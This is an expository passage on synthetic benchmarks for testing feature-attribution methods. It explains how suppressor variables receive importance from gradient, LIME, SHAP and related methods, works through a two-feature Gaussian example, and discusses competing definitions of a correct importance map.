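# Synthetic non-linear benchmarks for explanation methods: suppressor variables, background noise and ground-truth importance maps

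## Why attribution methods are tested on data with known answers

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input matters to a machine-learning model's prediction. For a photograph that a model has labelled "dog", it returns a score for every pixel, usually displayed as a coloured overlay. Researchers have proposed many such methods since the early 2010s, but the methods often disagree about the same model and picture, and for most real pictures nobody can say which one is right. Synthetic benchmarks avoid this problem because the researcher chooses which parts of the input carry the information. The researcher then generates artificial data accordingly, trains a model on it, and checks whether the methods point to those parts.

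The model in these tests is usually a classifier, a function f that takes an input x and returns a class or a score for each class. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of a pixel, the age of a patient or the count of a word in a document. Training fits f to examples whose class, the target y, is already known. An attribution method takes the trained classifier and returns one score per feature, and these scores form the importance map. For an image of 64 by 64 pixels, the map has 4,096 entries.

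Some importance maps describe a whole model, and others describe a single prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a network that predicts outcomes for patients in critical care. A global method gives age one score for the model, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient.

### What the methods compute

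A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and its weights look like an importance map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extends this idea to neural networks by taking the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. This derivative is the pixel's weight in a linear approximation of the network around the given image. A large gradient means that a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot.

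Gradients miss features whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example that amounts to f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives x no importance, even though moving x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′, called the baseline, to the actual input:

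importance of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score for x is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). For images, the usual baseline is a black image.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed in the forward pass. The total stays the same at every layer, down to the pixels.

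SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction, reveal the features one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected prediction. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. Computing this exactly is infeasible for an image, so practical versions approximate it, commonly by assuming that the features are statistically independent.

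*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which explains a classifier's output without looking inside the classifier. LIME makes many variants of an input by switching off words or image patches, collects the classifier's output for each variant, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

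Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) proposed PatternNet in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They assumed that a neuron's input is a mixture of signal and "distractor", meaning variation that does not affect the neuron's output. PatternNet estimates each neuron's signal direction from the covariance between its inputs and its output, then propagates back through the network using these directions in place of the weights. It is the only one of the six methods designed to leave irrelevant variation out of the map.

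The user's choices within a method also matter a great deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, cites a result by Sturmfels and colleagues that, for the same model and input, switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to an average baseline can change the sign of most features' attributions. The taxonomy treats the baseline as a modelling choice, since each baseline corresponds to a different question. That is fair, but a user who wants to know whether a pixel counted for or against a diagnosis can still get opposite answers.

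### What people want from the maps

Haufe and colleagues sort the uses of explanation methods into three groups, one of which is debugging. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction was based on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which showed that the classifier was relying on message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

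A second use is scientific discovery. If a model predicts a disease from an unsuspected interaction of genetic factors, a map of the important features might help geneticists decide what to study next. People also use maps to choose interventions. For example, if a bank uses a model to reject a loan application and the map highlights salary, the applicant learns that a higher salary would help. In intensive care, the highlighted feature might be a medication, and the user then assumes that changing it would alter the patient's prospects as well as the model's output.

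The newsgroup case worked because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. When the features are genes or areas of tissue, readers can't check the importance map this way and have to trust that it is right.

### Why real data cannot settle whether a map is correct

Real data have labels for the classes but not for the reasons behind them. According to *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023), the problem is that several explanations may be compatible with good performance, while the model relies on only one of them.

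Haufe and colleagues point out that expert judgment, the obvious substitute for known answers, can err in both directions. A radiologist will probably trust a mammogram model whose map highlights the tissue she considers cancerous and distrust one whose map highlights something else. She may therefore reject a correct map because the model exploits a statistical pattern that no human knows of, or approve a wrong map because it happens to match her expectations. Haufe and colleagues also cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which people accepted an AI system's recommendation regardless of whether it was correct, so showing users explanations and asking how convincing they are is unlikely to help.

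Another check uses photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects and measures how much of the importance falls inside the box. This assumes that the classifier relies on the object. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, cite earlier findings that classifiers failed to recognise a cow on a beach and reported a herd of sheep in a green hilly landscape that contained no sheep. For such a classifier, the correct map lies largely outside the box. They also note that on a related test, which checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, always choosing the centre of the picture does well.

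Removal tests avoid human annotation. The tester blanks out the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. But a half-blanked photograph is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that could separate artefacts of the altered data from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Even without such artefacts, a removal test measures whether the model's output depends on a feature. The output can depend on a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the target but helps the model cancel noise in other features.

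Haufe and colleagues regard axioms as useful sanity checks that do not define correctness. This seems right, because requiring scores to add up to the change in output does not determine which pixels should receive them.

A 2023 survey by Nauta and colleagues found that one in three papers on explainable AI evaluated their methods only with anecdotal evidence. The number of evaluation metrics has grown since then. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics, and they attribute the unreliability of many to the lack of any external reference.

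### Benchmarks with a built-in answer

The work that led to XAI-TRIS began in brain imaging, where researchers had been reading the weights of linear classifiers as maps of the brain regions involved. In 2014 Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, that a feature can have a large weight without any statistical relation to the target. The result mattered beyond brain imaging because linear models were thought to be easy to interpret, and several attribution methods generalise their weights.

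Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested this argument in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023, first published in 2022). They generated images in which one pattern of pixels indicated the class and another contained only interference, trained linear classifiers on them, and applied LRP, LIME, SHAP, PatternNet and other methods. Most of the methods could not distinguish the informative pixels from the interference. In *XAI-TRIS* (2023, journal version 2024), Clark, Wilming and Haufe extended the test to problems that a linear model cannot solve, using block-shaped figures on noisy backgrounds. Haufe is an author of all three papers, so the same research group produced both the theory and the tests.

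Other groups have also built benchmarks with known answers. In one of the first, Cortez and Embrechts computed labels for tables of random numbers from a formula, such as a weighted sum, and used the weights as the correct importances. Hesse and colleagues made FunnyBirds, a set of cartoon birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Removing a wing reveals the true background behind it, and the training set includes birds with missing parts, so the model has been trained on images like those in the removal test.

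CLEVR-XAI is the most photorealistic of the early benchmarks. Arras and colleagues rendered 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 solid shapes on a grey floor, and paired them with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The correct importance map for this question should fall on the sphere. They trained a network that answered 98.2% of these single-object questions correctly, then measured what share of each map's importance fell on the target object. LRP averaged 0.85, Integrated Gradients 0.71 and plain gradients 0.49. The ranking deserves some caution because the researchers tuned every method on the benchmark itself and reported its best variant. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 with the customary black baseline. One of the researchers, Samek, also co-invented LRP.

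*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) combines seven real tabular datasets with a synthetic generator that draws points in well-separated clusters and sets which features determine the label in each cluster.

Clark and colleagues criticize most such benchmarks for leaving out realistic correlation between an object and its background. In a photograph, the same light falls on both, so a model can use the background's brightness to correct the object's brightness. A benchmark without such correlation cannot be used to test whether a method wrongly presents background pixels used for this correction as evidence about the class.

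The objection applies fully to OpenXAI. Its generator sets the covariance matrix of every cluster to the identity, which makes the features within a cluster independent. Agarwal and colleagues chose this deliberately. They argue that if the label depends on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them, a model may predict accurately from C and D alone. An attribution method that correctly reports this would fail the test, because the answer key lists A and B. They prove that when the features are independent, any accurate model must rely on the features in the key.

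CLEVR-XAI is a less clear-cut case. Every scene has the same uniformly coloured floor, and Arras and colleagues describe the background as uninformative by construction. But the lighting direction varies between scenes, so the floor could in principle help a network correct the apparent colour of an object, much as Clark and colleagues describe. The benchmark counts all importance on the floor as error either way. The three best methods put more than 90% of their importance on objects of any kind, and none of the others averaged more than 73%. The benchmark cannot separate responses to the lighting from noise in the importance that falls outside the objects.

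Agarwal and colleagues have a serious reason for using independent features, but that choice tests most attribution methods under the most favorable condition. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, most of these methods assume independent features at some point in their definition. When features are correlated, the results can differ greatly. For some models with two perfectly correlated features, two standard ways of filling in the hidden values give Shapley values that differ by an arbitrary factor. Clark and colleagues accept the risk that OpenXAI was built to avoid. They put the correlation back into the background and define the correct answer by how they generated the data, regardless of which informative pixels the trained model uses.

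## How a feature with no information about the target receives importance

Suppose an electrode on the scalp records a brain signal together with the electrical activity of the heart, while a second electrode records the heart alone. Let z be the brain signal, +1 in one experimental condition and −1 in the other, and let d be the heartbeat. The two recordings and the target are then

x₁ = z + d,  x₂ = d,  y = z

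The second electrode is useless on its own for telling the conditions apart. The first works, but poorly if the heartbeat is strong. Subtracting the second from the first gives x₁ − x₂ = z, which is the target. The best linear classifier therefore has the weights (1, −1). Anyone who reads these weights as an importance map will conclude that both electrodes pick up the brain signal equally well.

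The example comes from a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, which also gives a version based on time. A classifier that detects the response to a stimulus may subtract the brain activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. Both periods then get large weights, even though the brain cannot respond before the stimulus appears.

### Suppressors and confounders

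The second electrode is a suppressor variable: it is statistically independent of the target, but it improves the prediction because it helps to remove noise from an informative feature. A confounder also sits beside an informative feature, but its arrows point elsewhere:

```
suppressor:   y  →  x₁  ←  x₂
confounder:   y  ←  x₂  →  x₁
```

In the first diagram, the target and the suppressor both influence x₁, which makes x₁ a collider, the statistical term for a variable with two incoming arrows. The value of x₂ alone gives no information about y, but it helps predict y once x₁ is known. If x₁ and x₂ are both high, the noise probably explains the high value of x₁, but if x₁ is high and x₂ is low, the target probably explains it.

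In the second diagram, x₂ influences both x₁ and the target y, so x₁ carries information about y without any direct link between them. For example, one archive might supply most of the horse pictures in a dataset and stamp a watermark on all its pictures. The archive is then a confounder, and the watermark predicts horses. A classifier that relies on the watermark fails on pictures from elsewhere, whereas one that uses a suppressor still works as long as the noise keeps affecting both features in the same way. An importance map does not show whether a feature is a suppressor or is linked to the target through a confounder.

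Medical data probably contain many suppressors. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because baseline blood pressure depends on age, a model can use age to correct the reading. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A clinician who sees sex highlighted in the importance map may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. In photographs, the background can also be a suppressor when it reveals the lighting.

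Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate a case of this kind, in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes whatever they eat. By these figures, if the reading is 130, the probability of diabetes is about 93% for a patient with an intake of 35 and about 0.5% for one with an intake of 85. Carbohydrate intake alone gives no information about diabetes, but it changes how likely diabetes is at a given glucose reading.

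The idea of a suppressor dates from the 1940s, and Martin and Haufe note that the definitions proposed since then partly contradict each other. Their own broad definition covers any feature whose path to the target runs through a collider, including features that are informative themselves. *Synergy, suppression and immorality* (2015) defines a suppressor in regression more narrowly, as a variable that is uncorrelated or nearly uncorrelated with the target but adds to the predictive power of another variable. It also points out that the relation is symmetric. Someone who knew the experimental condition could recover the heartbeat from the first electrode by subtracting z, which would then be the suppressor.

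### A model with two features

Noise seldom appears in two features as an exact copy. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, allowed the noise to be correlated to any degree, and worked out what the common attribution methods return. Their model is

x₁ = z + η₁,  x₂ = η₂,  y = z

where z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are Gaussian with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. Only x₁ depends on the class.

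The best classifier follows from a short argument. Since the two noise terms are correlated, x₂ can serve to predict the noise in x₁, and the best prediction is r·x₂ with r = c·s₁/s₂, the slope of a regression of η₁ on η₂. The classifier subtracts this prediction from x₁ and decides by the sign of the result:

f(x) = k(x₁ − r·x₂),  so w₁ = k and w₂ = −k·c·s₁/s₂

The factor k = (1 + r²)^(−1/2) only scales the weight vector to length 1. The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise terms are uncorrelated.

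If s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, then r is about 1.01 and the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. With x₁ alone, the noise variance is 0.8 and the best classifier is right about 87% of the time. Subtracting r·x₂ lowers the noise variance to s₁²(1 − c²) = 0.288 and raises the accuracy to about 97%. So x₂ adds about ten percentage points, although a classifier that had only x₂ would do no better than chance.

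The suppressor's weight reflects the noise and carries no information about the signal. Changing c from 0.8 to −0.8 changes w₂ from −0.71 to +0.71, although x₂ is unrelated to the target in both cases. *Learning how to explain neural networks* makes the same point geometrically: if the direction of the noise rotates while the signal stays fixed, the weight vector rotates too. The suppressor can even receive the larger weight. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues constructed a case in which the optimal weight on the uninformative channel is twice as large as the weight on the informative one. In their sample, the class had a correlation of 0.83 with the informative channel, 0.04 with the uninformative one, and 0.92 with the classifier's output.

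The opposite error, in which an informative feature receives no weight, is also possible. Suppose x₂ contains some of the signal, so that x₂ = εz + η₂. For ε = c·s₂/s₁, which is about 0.63 with the numbers above, the optimal weight of x₂ is exactly zero. A classifier that used x₂ alone would be right about 81% of the time, but x₂ adds nothing to what x₁ already provides. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warn of both errors with the example of a surgeon who consults a weight map to decide which tissue to spare. The surgeon might protect tissue unrelated to the function in question and cut tissue that is involved in it.

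### What the attribution methods return

For example, an input from class +1 with noise of −0.8 in both features has x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = −0.8. The model's output is 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.71 × 0.8 = 0.71, which is positive, so the classification is correct. With x₁ alone, the decision would have been close.

The gradient of a linear function is its weight vector, so the gradient method returns 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂ for every input. LIME's linear fit has about the same slopes because this classifier is already linear. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues cite a proof by Garreau and von Luxburg that LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to the gradient if LIME draws its samples from an uncorrelated Gaussian.

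A linear model has a constant gradient, so Integrated Gradients gives each feature the score wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), where x′ is the baseline. With a baseline of zero, which is also the average of the data, x₁ gets 0.14 and x₂ gets 0.57. The method therefore attributes 80% of the output to x₂, which carries no information about the class. LRP gives the same scores when it divides the output in proportion to the contributions wⱼxⱼ.

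One of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients requires a non-zero score for a feature whenever the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and the model's outputs for them differ. Changing only x₂, the suppressor, changes this model's output, so any method that satisfies the axiom must give x₂ importance for some inputs.

SHAP has two versions that differ in how they fill in hidden features. The common version uses marginal expectations, which average over the hidden feature's values in the whole dataset, regardless of the visible feature's value. For a linear model, this gives wⱼ times the difference between xⱼ and its average, so x₁ again gets 0.14 and x₂ gets 0.57. The calculation combines values of x₁ and x₂ that rarely occur together, which removes the correlation that made x₂ useful.

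The other version uses conditional expectations, so it averages only over values that are plausible given the visible feature. One might expect this to solve the problem, because it takes the correlation into account. The calculation for two features is short enough to check:

- With nothing visible, the expected output is 0.
- With only x₂ visible, it is still 0, because x₂ is no guide to the class.
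- With only x₁ visible, it is 0.16.
- With both visible, it is 0.71.

When x₂ comes first, it contributes 0, and when it comes second, it contributes 0.71 − 0.16 = 0.55. Its score is the average of the two, about 0.27, and x₁ gets 0.44. The general formula for x₂ is

(k/2)(c²·h(x₁) − r·x₂),  with h(x₁) = x₁ − tanh(x₁/s₁²)

where h(x₁) is the expected noise in x₁ given its value. The suppressor's score thus depends on x₁ as well as on x₂. Conditional expectations have halved the false-positive attribution in this example without removing it.

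Martin and Haufe found the same in the breakfast simulation. Their Shapley values measure the change in the actual probability of diabetes, so neither a shortcut nor a badly trained model causes the problem. For a glucose reading of 130, a carbohydrate intake of 85 has a score of about −0.09. Taken at face value, this would mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Counterfactual explanations describe the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision. For a linear classifier with a weight vector w of length 1, the nearest point on the decision boundary is x − f(x)·w. In the example, reaching this point means lowering x₁ by 0.50 and raising x₂ by 0.50, although changing x₂ in the real world would not affect the class.

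Permutation importance scores a feature for the whole model by shuffling the feature's values across the examples and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues measure the error as the squared difference between the model's output and the class. Shuffling x₂ raises this error by 2k²c²s₁², or 0.51, and shuffling x₁ raises it by 2k + 2k²c²s₁², or 1.91. Shuffling x₂ also lowers the model's accuracy from 97% to about 81%, which is below the 87% that x₁ achieves alone. The model still subtracts x₂ from x₁, but after the shuffle this adds noise to x₁.

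The table gives the scores for the numbers used above. Gradient, LIME, permutation importance, pixel flipping, activation pattern, FIRM and the two R² scores apply to the model as a whole, and the other scores apply to the input x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = −0.8.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient; LIME up to a constant factor | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.14 | 0.57 |
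| SHAP, marginal expectations | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| SHAP, conditional expectations | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Counterfactual (change needed) | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values of R², model refitted for each subset | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Shapley values of R², single fitted model | 0.78 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 0.91 | 0 |
| FIRM | 0.68 | 0 |
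| M-plot (height of the curve) | 0.16 | 0 |

A few of these values differ from what the formulas in the 2023 paper give. Its printed expression for Integrated Gradients contains squares of the feature values, which cannot be right for a linear model, and its counterfactual point does not lie on the decision boundary. Correcting these errors does not change the paper's main conclusion that most of the methods it examines give importance to x₂ when the noise is correlated.

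### Methods that give the suppressor zero

The activation pattern, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed as the remedy for linear models, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)),  or for all features at once  a = Cov(x)·w

Here Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the data. For the suppressor, the calculation is

a₂ = k·Cov(x₂, x₁) − k·r·Var(x₂) = k·c·s₁·s₂ − k·(c·s₁/s₂)·s₂² = 0

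The two terms cancel for any choice of s₁, s₂ and c. For the informative feature, a₁ = k(1 + s₁²(1 − c²)), which is 0.91 in the example. The 1 in this formula is the variance of the signal. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues omit it from their printed result, but it belongs there because the variance of x₁ is s₁² + 1. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) gives this variance for the same model.

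The cancellation occurs because the classifier subtracts from x₁ everything that x₂ can predict. Its output therefore does not vary with x₂ across the dataset, and in this Gaussian model the two are statistically independent. The gradient instead measures how the output would change if x₂ changed while x₁ stayed fixed. In the electrode example, a stronger heartbeat raises both recordings and leaves their difference unchanged, but editing the second recording alone would change the output. Haufe and colleagues use cases like this to question what it means for a model to base its decision on a feature.

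Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explain the difference with two kinds of model. A forward model describes how hidden sources produce the measurements, for example how strongly a brain signal shows up at each electrode. A backward model, such as a classifier, recovers the source from the measurements, so its weights serve both to extract the signal and to remove noise. The activation pattern converts these weights into the coefficients of a forward model, which show where the signal is present. It also corrects the opposite error described earlier. When x₂ contains enough of the signal to be informative but is redundant, its weight is 0, but its activation pattern value is 1.14, compared with 1.80 for x₁ (with the weights again scaled to length 1).

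Three other methods return zero for x₂: the M-plot, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) and the activation pattern. An M-plot shows the average output among examples that share a given value of one feature. Its line for x₂ is flat at zero because x₂ does not predict the output. A partial dependence plot, the more familiar tool, instead averages over all values of the other features regardless of their correlation with x₂, so its line has slope −0.71. FIRM condenses an M-plot into one number by taking the standard deviation of its curve. Wilming, Budding and colleagues note that for a linear model and Gaussian data, FIRM is the activation pattern with each feature rescaled by its standard deviation.

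The third is a Shapley value that divides up R², the share of the target's variance that a regression explains. When the features and the target are standardised, R² can be written as the sum of each feature's weight times its correlation with the target. If a single fitted model supplies the weights, x₂ always receives zero because its correlation with the target is zero. But using a single model is a shortcut. The original procedure refits the model for every subset of features, and R² then rises from 0.56 with x₁ alone to 0.78 with both, so x₂ receives 0.11, half of the increase. Martin and Haufe likewise caution that a zero Shapley value for a suppressor holds only for this example and this approximation.

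All four methods use the training data's statistics, including the correlations between features, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues attribute the zeros to this. That can't be the whole explanation, because SHAP with conditional expectations uses the same correlations and still gives x₂ a score. The four methods differ from it by relating each feature separately to the output or the target. Conditional SHAP also counts what x₂ adds once x₁ is known, so it gives x₂ credit for removing noise.

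Methods that treat features one at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and the target is their product. Neither feature is related to the target by itself, but together they determine it completely. Martin and Haufe use a product of two features to argue that one-at-a-time measures are not enough. An activation pattern would also give both features zero, even for a model that computes the product perfectly. The two-feature Gaussian model contains no such interaction, so it is a favorable test for these methods. PatternNet and PatternLocal, the latter from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), extend the idea to non-linear models, and whitening tries to remove the correlations before training.

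The linear benchmark by Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggests that the results for two features carry over to at least 64. Its images of 8 by 8 pixels contained a class signal in the upper left and lower left corners and strong interference in the upper left and upper right, so the upper right pixels could only act as suppressors. Over 100 datasets, LIME and permutation importance scored only around 0.6 at separating informative from uninformative pixels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activation pattern, FIRM and PatternNet came close to 1 when the signal was strong. Permutation importance and LRP gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, where the signal appeared without interference. This fits the algebra, because the upper right pixels help cancel the interference in the upper left, while the lower left has none to cancel.

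### Why faithfulness tests favour the suppressor

Researchers often call an importance map "faithful" if it does well in a removal test. In one such test, pixel flipping, the tester deletes pixels in order of importance, and a steep fall in the model's performance counts in favour of the map.

In the two-feature model, the simplest way to delete a feature is to set its weight to zero. Deleting x₂ raises the squared error by k²c²s₁², or 0.25, and deleting x₁ raises it by 1.02. Accuracy falls from 97% to 87% without x₂ and to 50% without x₁. By this test, a map that gives x₂ some importance looks correct, and the activation pattern, which gives it none, seems to omit a feature that adds ten percentage points of accuracy. The drop in performance from deleting a feature is itself an importance score, so Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues list pixel flipping among the methods that attribute importance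 to suppressors.

With only two features, a map that ranks x₁ first would still score better under pixel flipping. In images, the suppressor can rank first because neighbouring pixels often repeat the same information. Suppose four pixels each show x₁ and the model gives each of them a quarter of the weight w₁, while a fifth pixel shows x₂. The model computes the same function as before, so it is still right 97% of the time. Its gradient is about 0.18 for each of the four informative pixels and −0.71 for the suppressor, so the gradient map ranks the suppressor first. The activation pattern gives each informative pixel 0.91 and the suppressor 0.

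Deleting the top pixel of the gradient map lowers the accuracy from 97% to 87%. Deleting a top pixel of the activation pattern lowers it only to about 96%, because three copies remain. By this measure the gradient map is far more faithful. Some tests delete each pixel separately and correlate the loss of accuracy with the size of the pixel's score. On such a test the gradient map would get a correlation of 1 and the activation pattern would get −1, even though only the activation pattern picks out the pixels that carry information about the class.

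The preferred map can change if the tester keeps deleting pixels. Deleting the informative pixels one by one reduces accuracy to 96%, 87%, 67% and then 50%. If the tester deletes the suppressor first, accuracy drops immediately to 87% and stays there until the last informative pixel is deleted. A tester who looks at the whole curve would therefore prefer the activation pattern, while one who looks only at the first deletion would prefer the gradient. Pixel flipping does not always favour suppressors, but the map it favours depends on how much of the curve the tester uses, which is unrelated to which pixels are informative.

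Some researchers retrain the model after each deletion, a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain), so that it is never tested on unfamiliar, half-deleted inputs. This prevents artefacts, but suppressors still receive importance. No classifier trained on x₁ alone can exceed 87% accuracy in this example, so retraining without x₂ lowers accuracy by the same ten percentage points.

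## Which features a correct explanation may highlight

The suppressor in the two-feature model is independent of the class, yet without it the classifier's accuracy falls from 97% to 87%. Whether an attribution method errs by giving it importance depends on what "important" means. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe two candidate definitions. Under the model-based definition, a feature is important if it influences the model's output. Under the data-based definition, it can be important only if it is statistically dependent on the target:

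F⁺(model) = features that influence the output of f

F⁺(dep) = features j for which p(xⱼ, y) ≠ p(xⱼ)·p(y) for some values of xⱼ and y

In the two-feature model, the first set contains x₁ and x₂, and the second contains only x₁. For a linear model, the first set is the features with non-zero weights. Wilming, Budding and colleagues did not try to define this set precisely for more complex models. The second set does not depend on the model, so anyone who generates the data knows it in advance.

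### The statistical association property

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues turn the data-based definition into a requirement for attribution methods, the statistical association property (SAP). A method has the SAP if any statistically significant non-zero importance that it gives to a single feature indicates an association between that feature and the target:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are statistically dependent

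Here eⱼ is the importance score of feature j. A feature that is independent of the target must receive no importance, but a dependent feature may also receive none.

The SAP is therefore a necessary but rather weak condition. A method that returned a blank map for every input would satisfy it, as would one that ignored the model and reported each feature's covariance with the true label. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* rejects the second method because it would "explain the task, not the model". The SAP also allows a map to highlight confounded features, such as a watermark that appears on most of the horse pictures. It limits which features a map may highlight, but a particular model may use only some of them.

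### The argument from purposes

Haufe and colleagues defend the SAP by looking at how people use importance maps. They argue that debugging, scientific discovery and the choice of interventions all involve a conclusion about how the highlighted feature relates to the target. That conclusion is false if the feature is a suppressor.

A radiologist debugging a model may discard it for using tissue unrelated to cancer, even though the model is properly using that tissue to correct for noise. *Feature salience* (2026), from the same research group, adds that even a watermark might receive importance only because it acts as a suppressor, without any shortcut learning.

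The problem is worse when the feature is a legally protected attribute. Let x₁ be the blood marker from the earlier example and x₂ the patient's sex, which acts as a suppressor. A regulator who sees sex highlighted might order its removal. In the two-feature model, the full classifier's output is uncorrelated with x₂. Removing x₂ leaves the classifier with only x₁, which raises the correlation to 0.53 and creates the dependence on sex that the regulator wanted to prevent.

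If an explanation used for discovery highlighted a suppressor, researchers would waste follow-up experiments on it. A suppressor would also be useless as a target for intervention, since changing it can't alter the real outcome. But the SAP is not enough to ensure that highlighted features are useful targets. A symptom is associated with the disease that causes it, so a method with the SAP may highlight the symptom, although treating it may not affect the disease.

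The argument shows that people draw false conclusions from maps that include suppressors, but not quite that the maps are wrong. One could keep the maps and tell users that they show only what the model's output responds to. Haufe and colleagues would accept some of this. They allow for several notions of a correct explanation, and they mention a developer who wants to know which features a model uses so that she can delete the rest. A map without the suppressor would be harmful to her. But they claim that a map that suits her cannot also serve the physician and the regulator, and that the inventors of attribution methods rarely specify which of these people they have in mind.

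### The case for showing what the model uses

A map that omits the suppressor can mislead people who need to know how the model behaves. Suppose the second electrode comes loose and its readings become random, so they no longer match the noise in the first. Accuracy would drop to about 81%, as in the shuffling test. A technician whose map gave that electrode zero importance would have no reason to check it. Someone could also manipulate the classifier by altering that electrode's readings.

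Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give this position a causal basis. They distinguish the features of the real object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. They argue that the inputs cause the output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world, and that an attribution method should measure that effect. This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction about suppressors. When Haufe and colleagues question whether the model "uses" the second electrode, they are considering a stronger heartbeat, which leaves the output unchanged. Janzing and colleagues are considering an edit to the second recording alone, which changes the output.

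Janzing and colleagues' main example is a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₂ always equals x₁ and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Although the model's output doesn't depend on x₂, Shapley values with conditional expectations split the credit equally, giving each feature 0.25 when x₁ = 1 and −0.25 when x₁ = 0. With marginal expectations, x₂ gets zero. The inventors of SHAP had treated the marginal version as a convenient approximation to the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right method and that attempts to "improve" it are misguided.

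Sundararajan and Najmi's *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) likewise treats attribution as a question about the prediction, such as how much a feature influenced a loan decision. It proposed an axiom called Dummy, under which a feature must get zero attribution if changing it never changes the model's output. The activation pattern correctly gives the suppressor zero, but it violates Dummy. An unused copy of x₁ has the same covariance with the output as x₁ itself, so the activation pattern can highlight a feature that the model doesn't use.

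A method can still satisfy both Dummy and the SAP by highlighting only features that the model uses and that are dependent on the target. However, the SAP conflicts with the requirement that every feature the model uses receive some importance. The electrode example supports this requirement when the map is meant to describe the model's weak points, but it is much weaker support when the map is meant to show where the evidence for a diagnosis lies.

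### "True to the model" and "true to the data"

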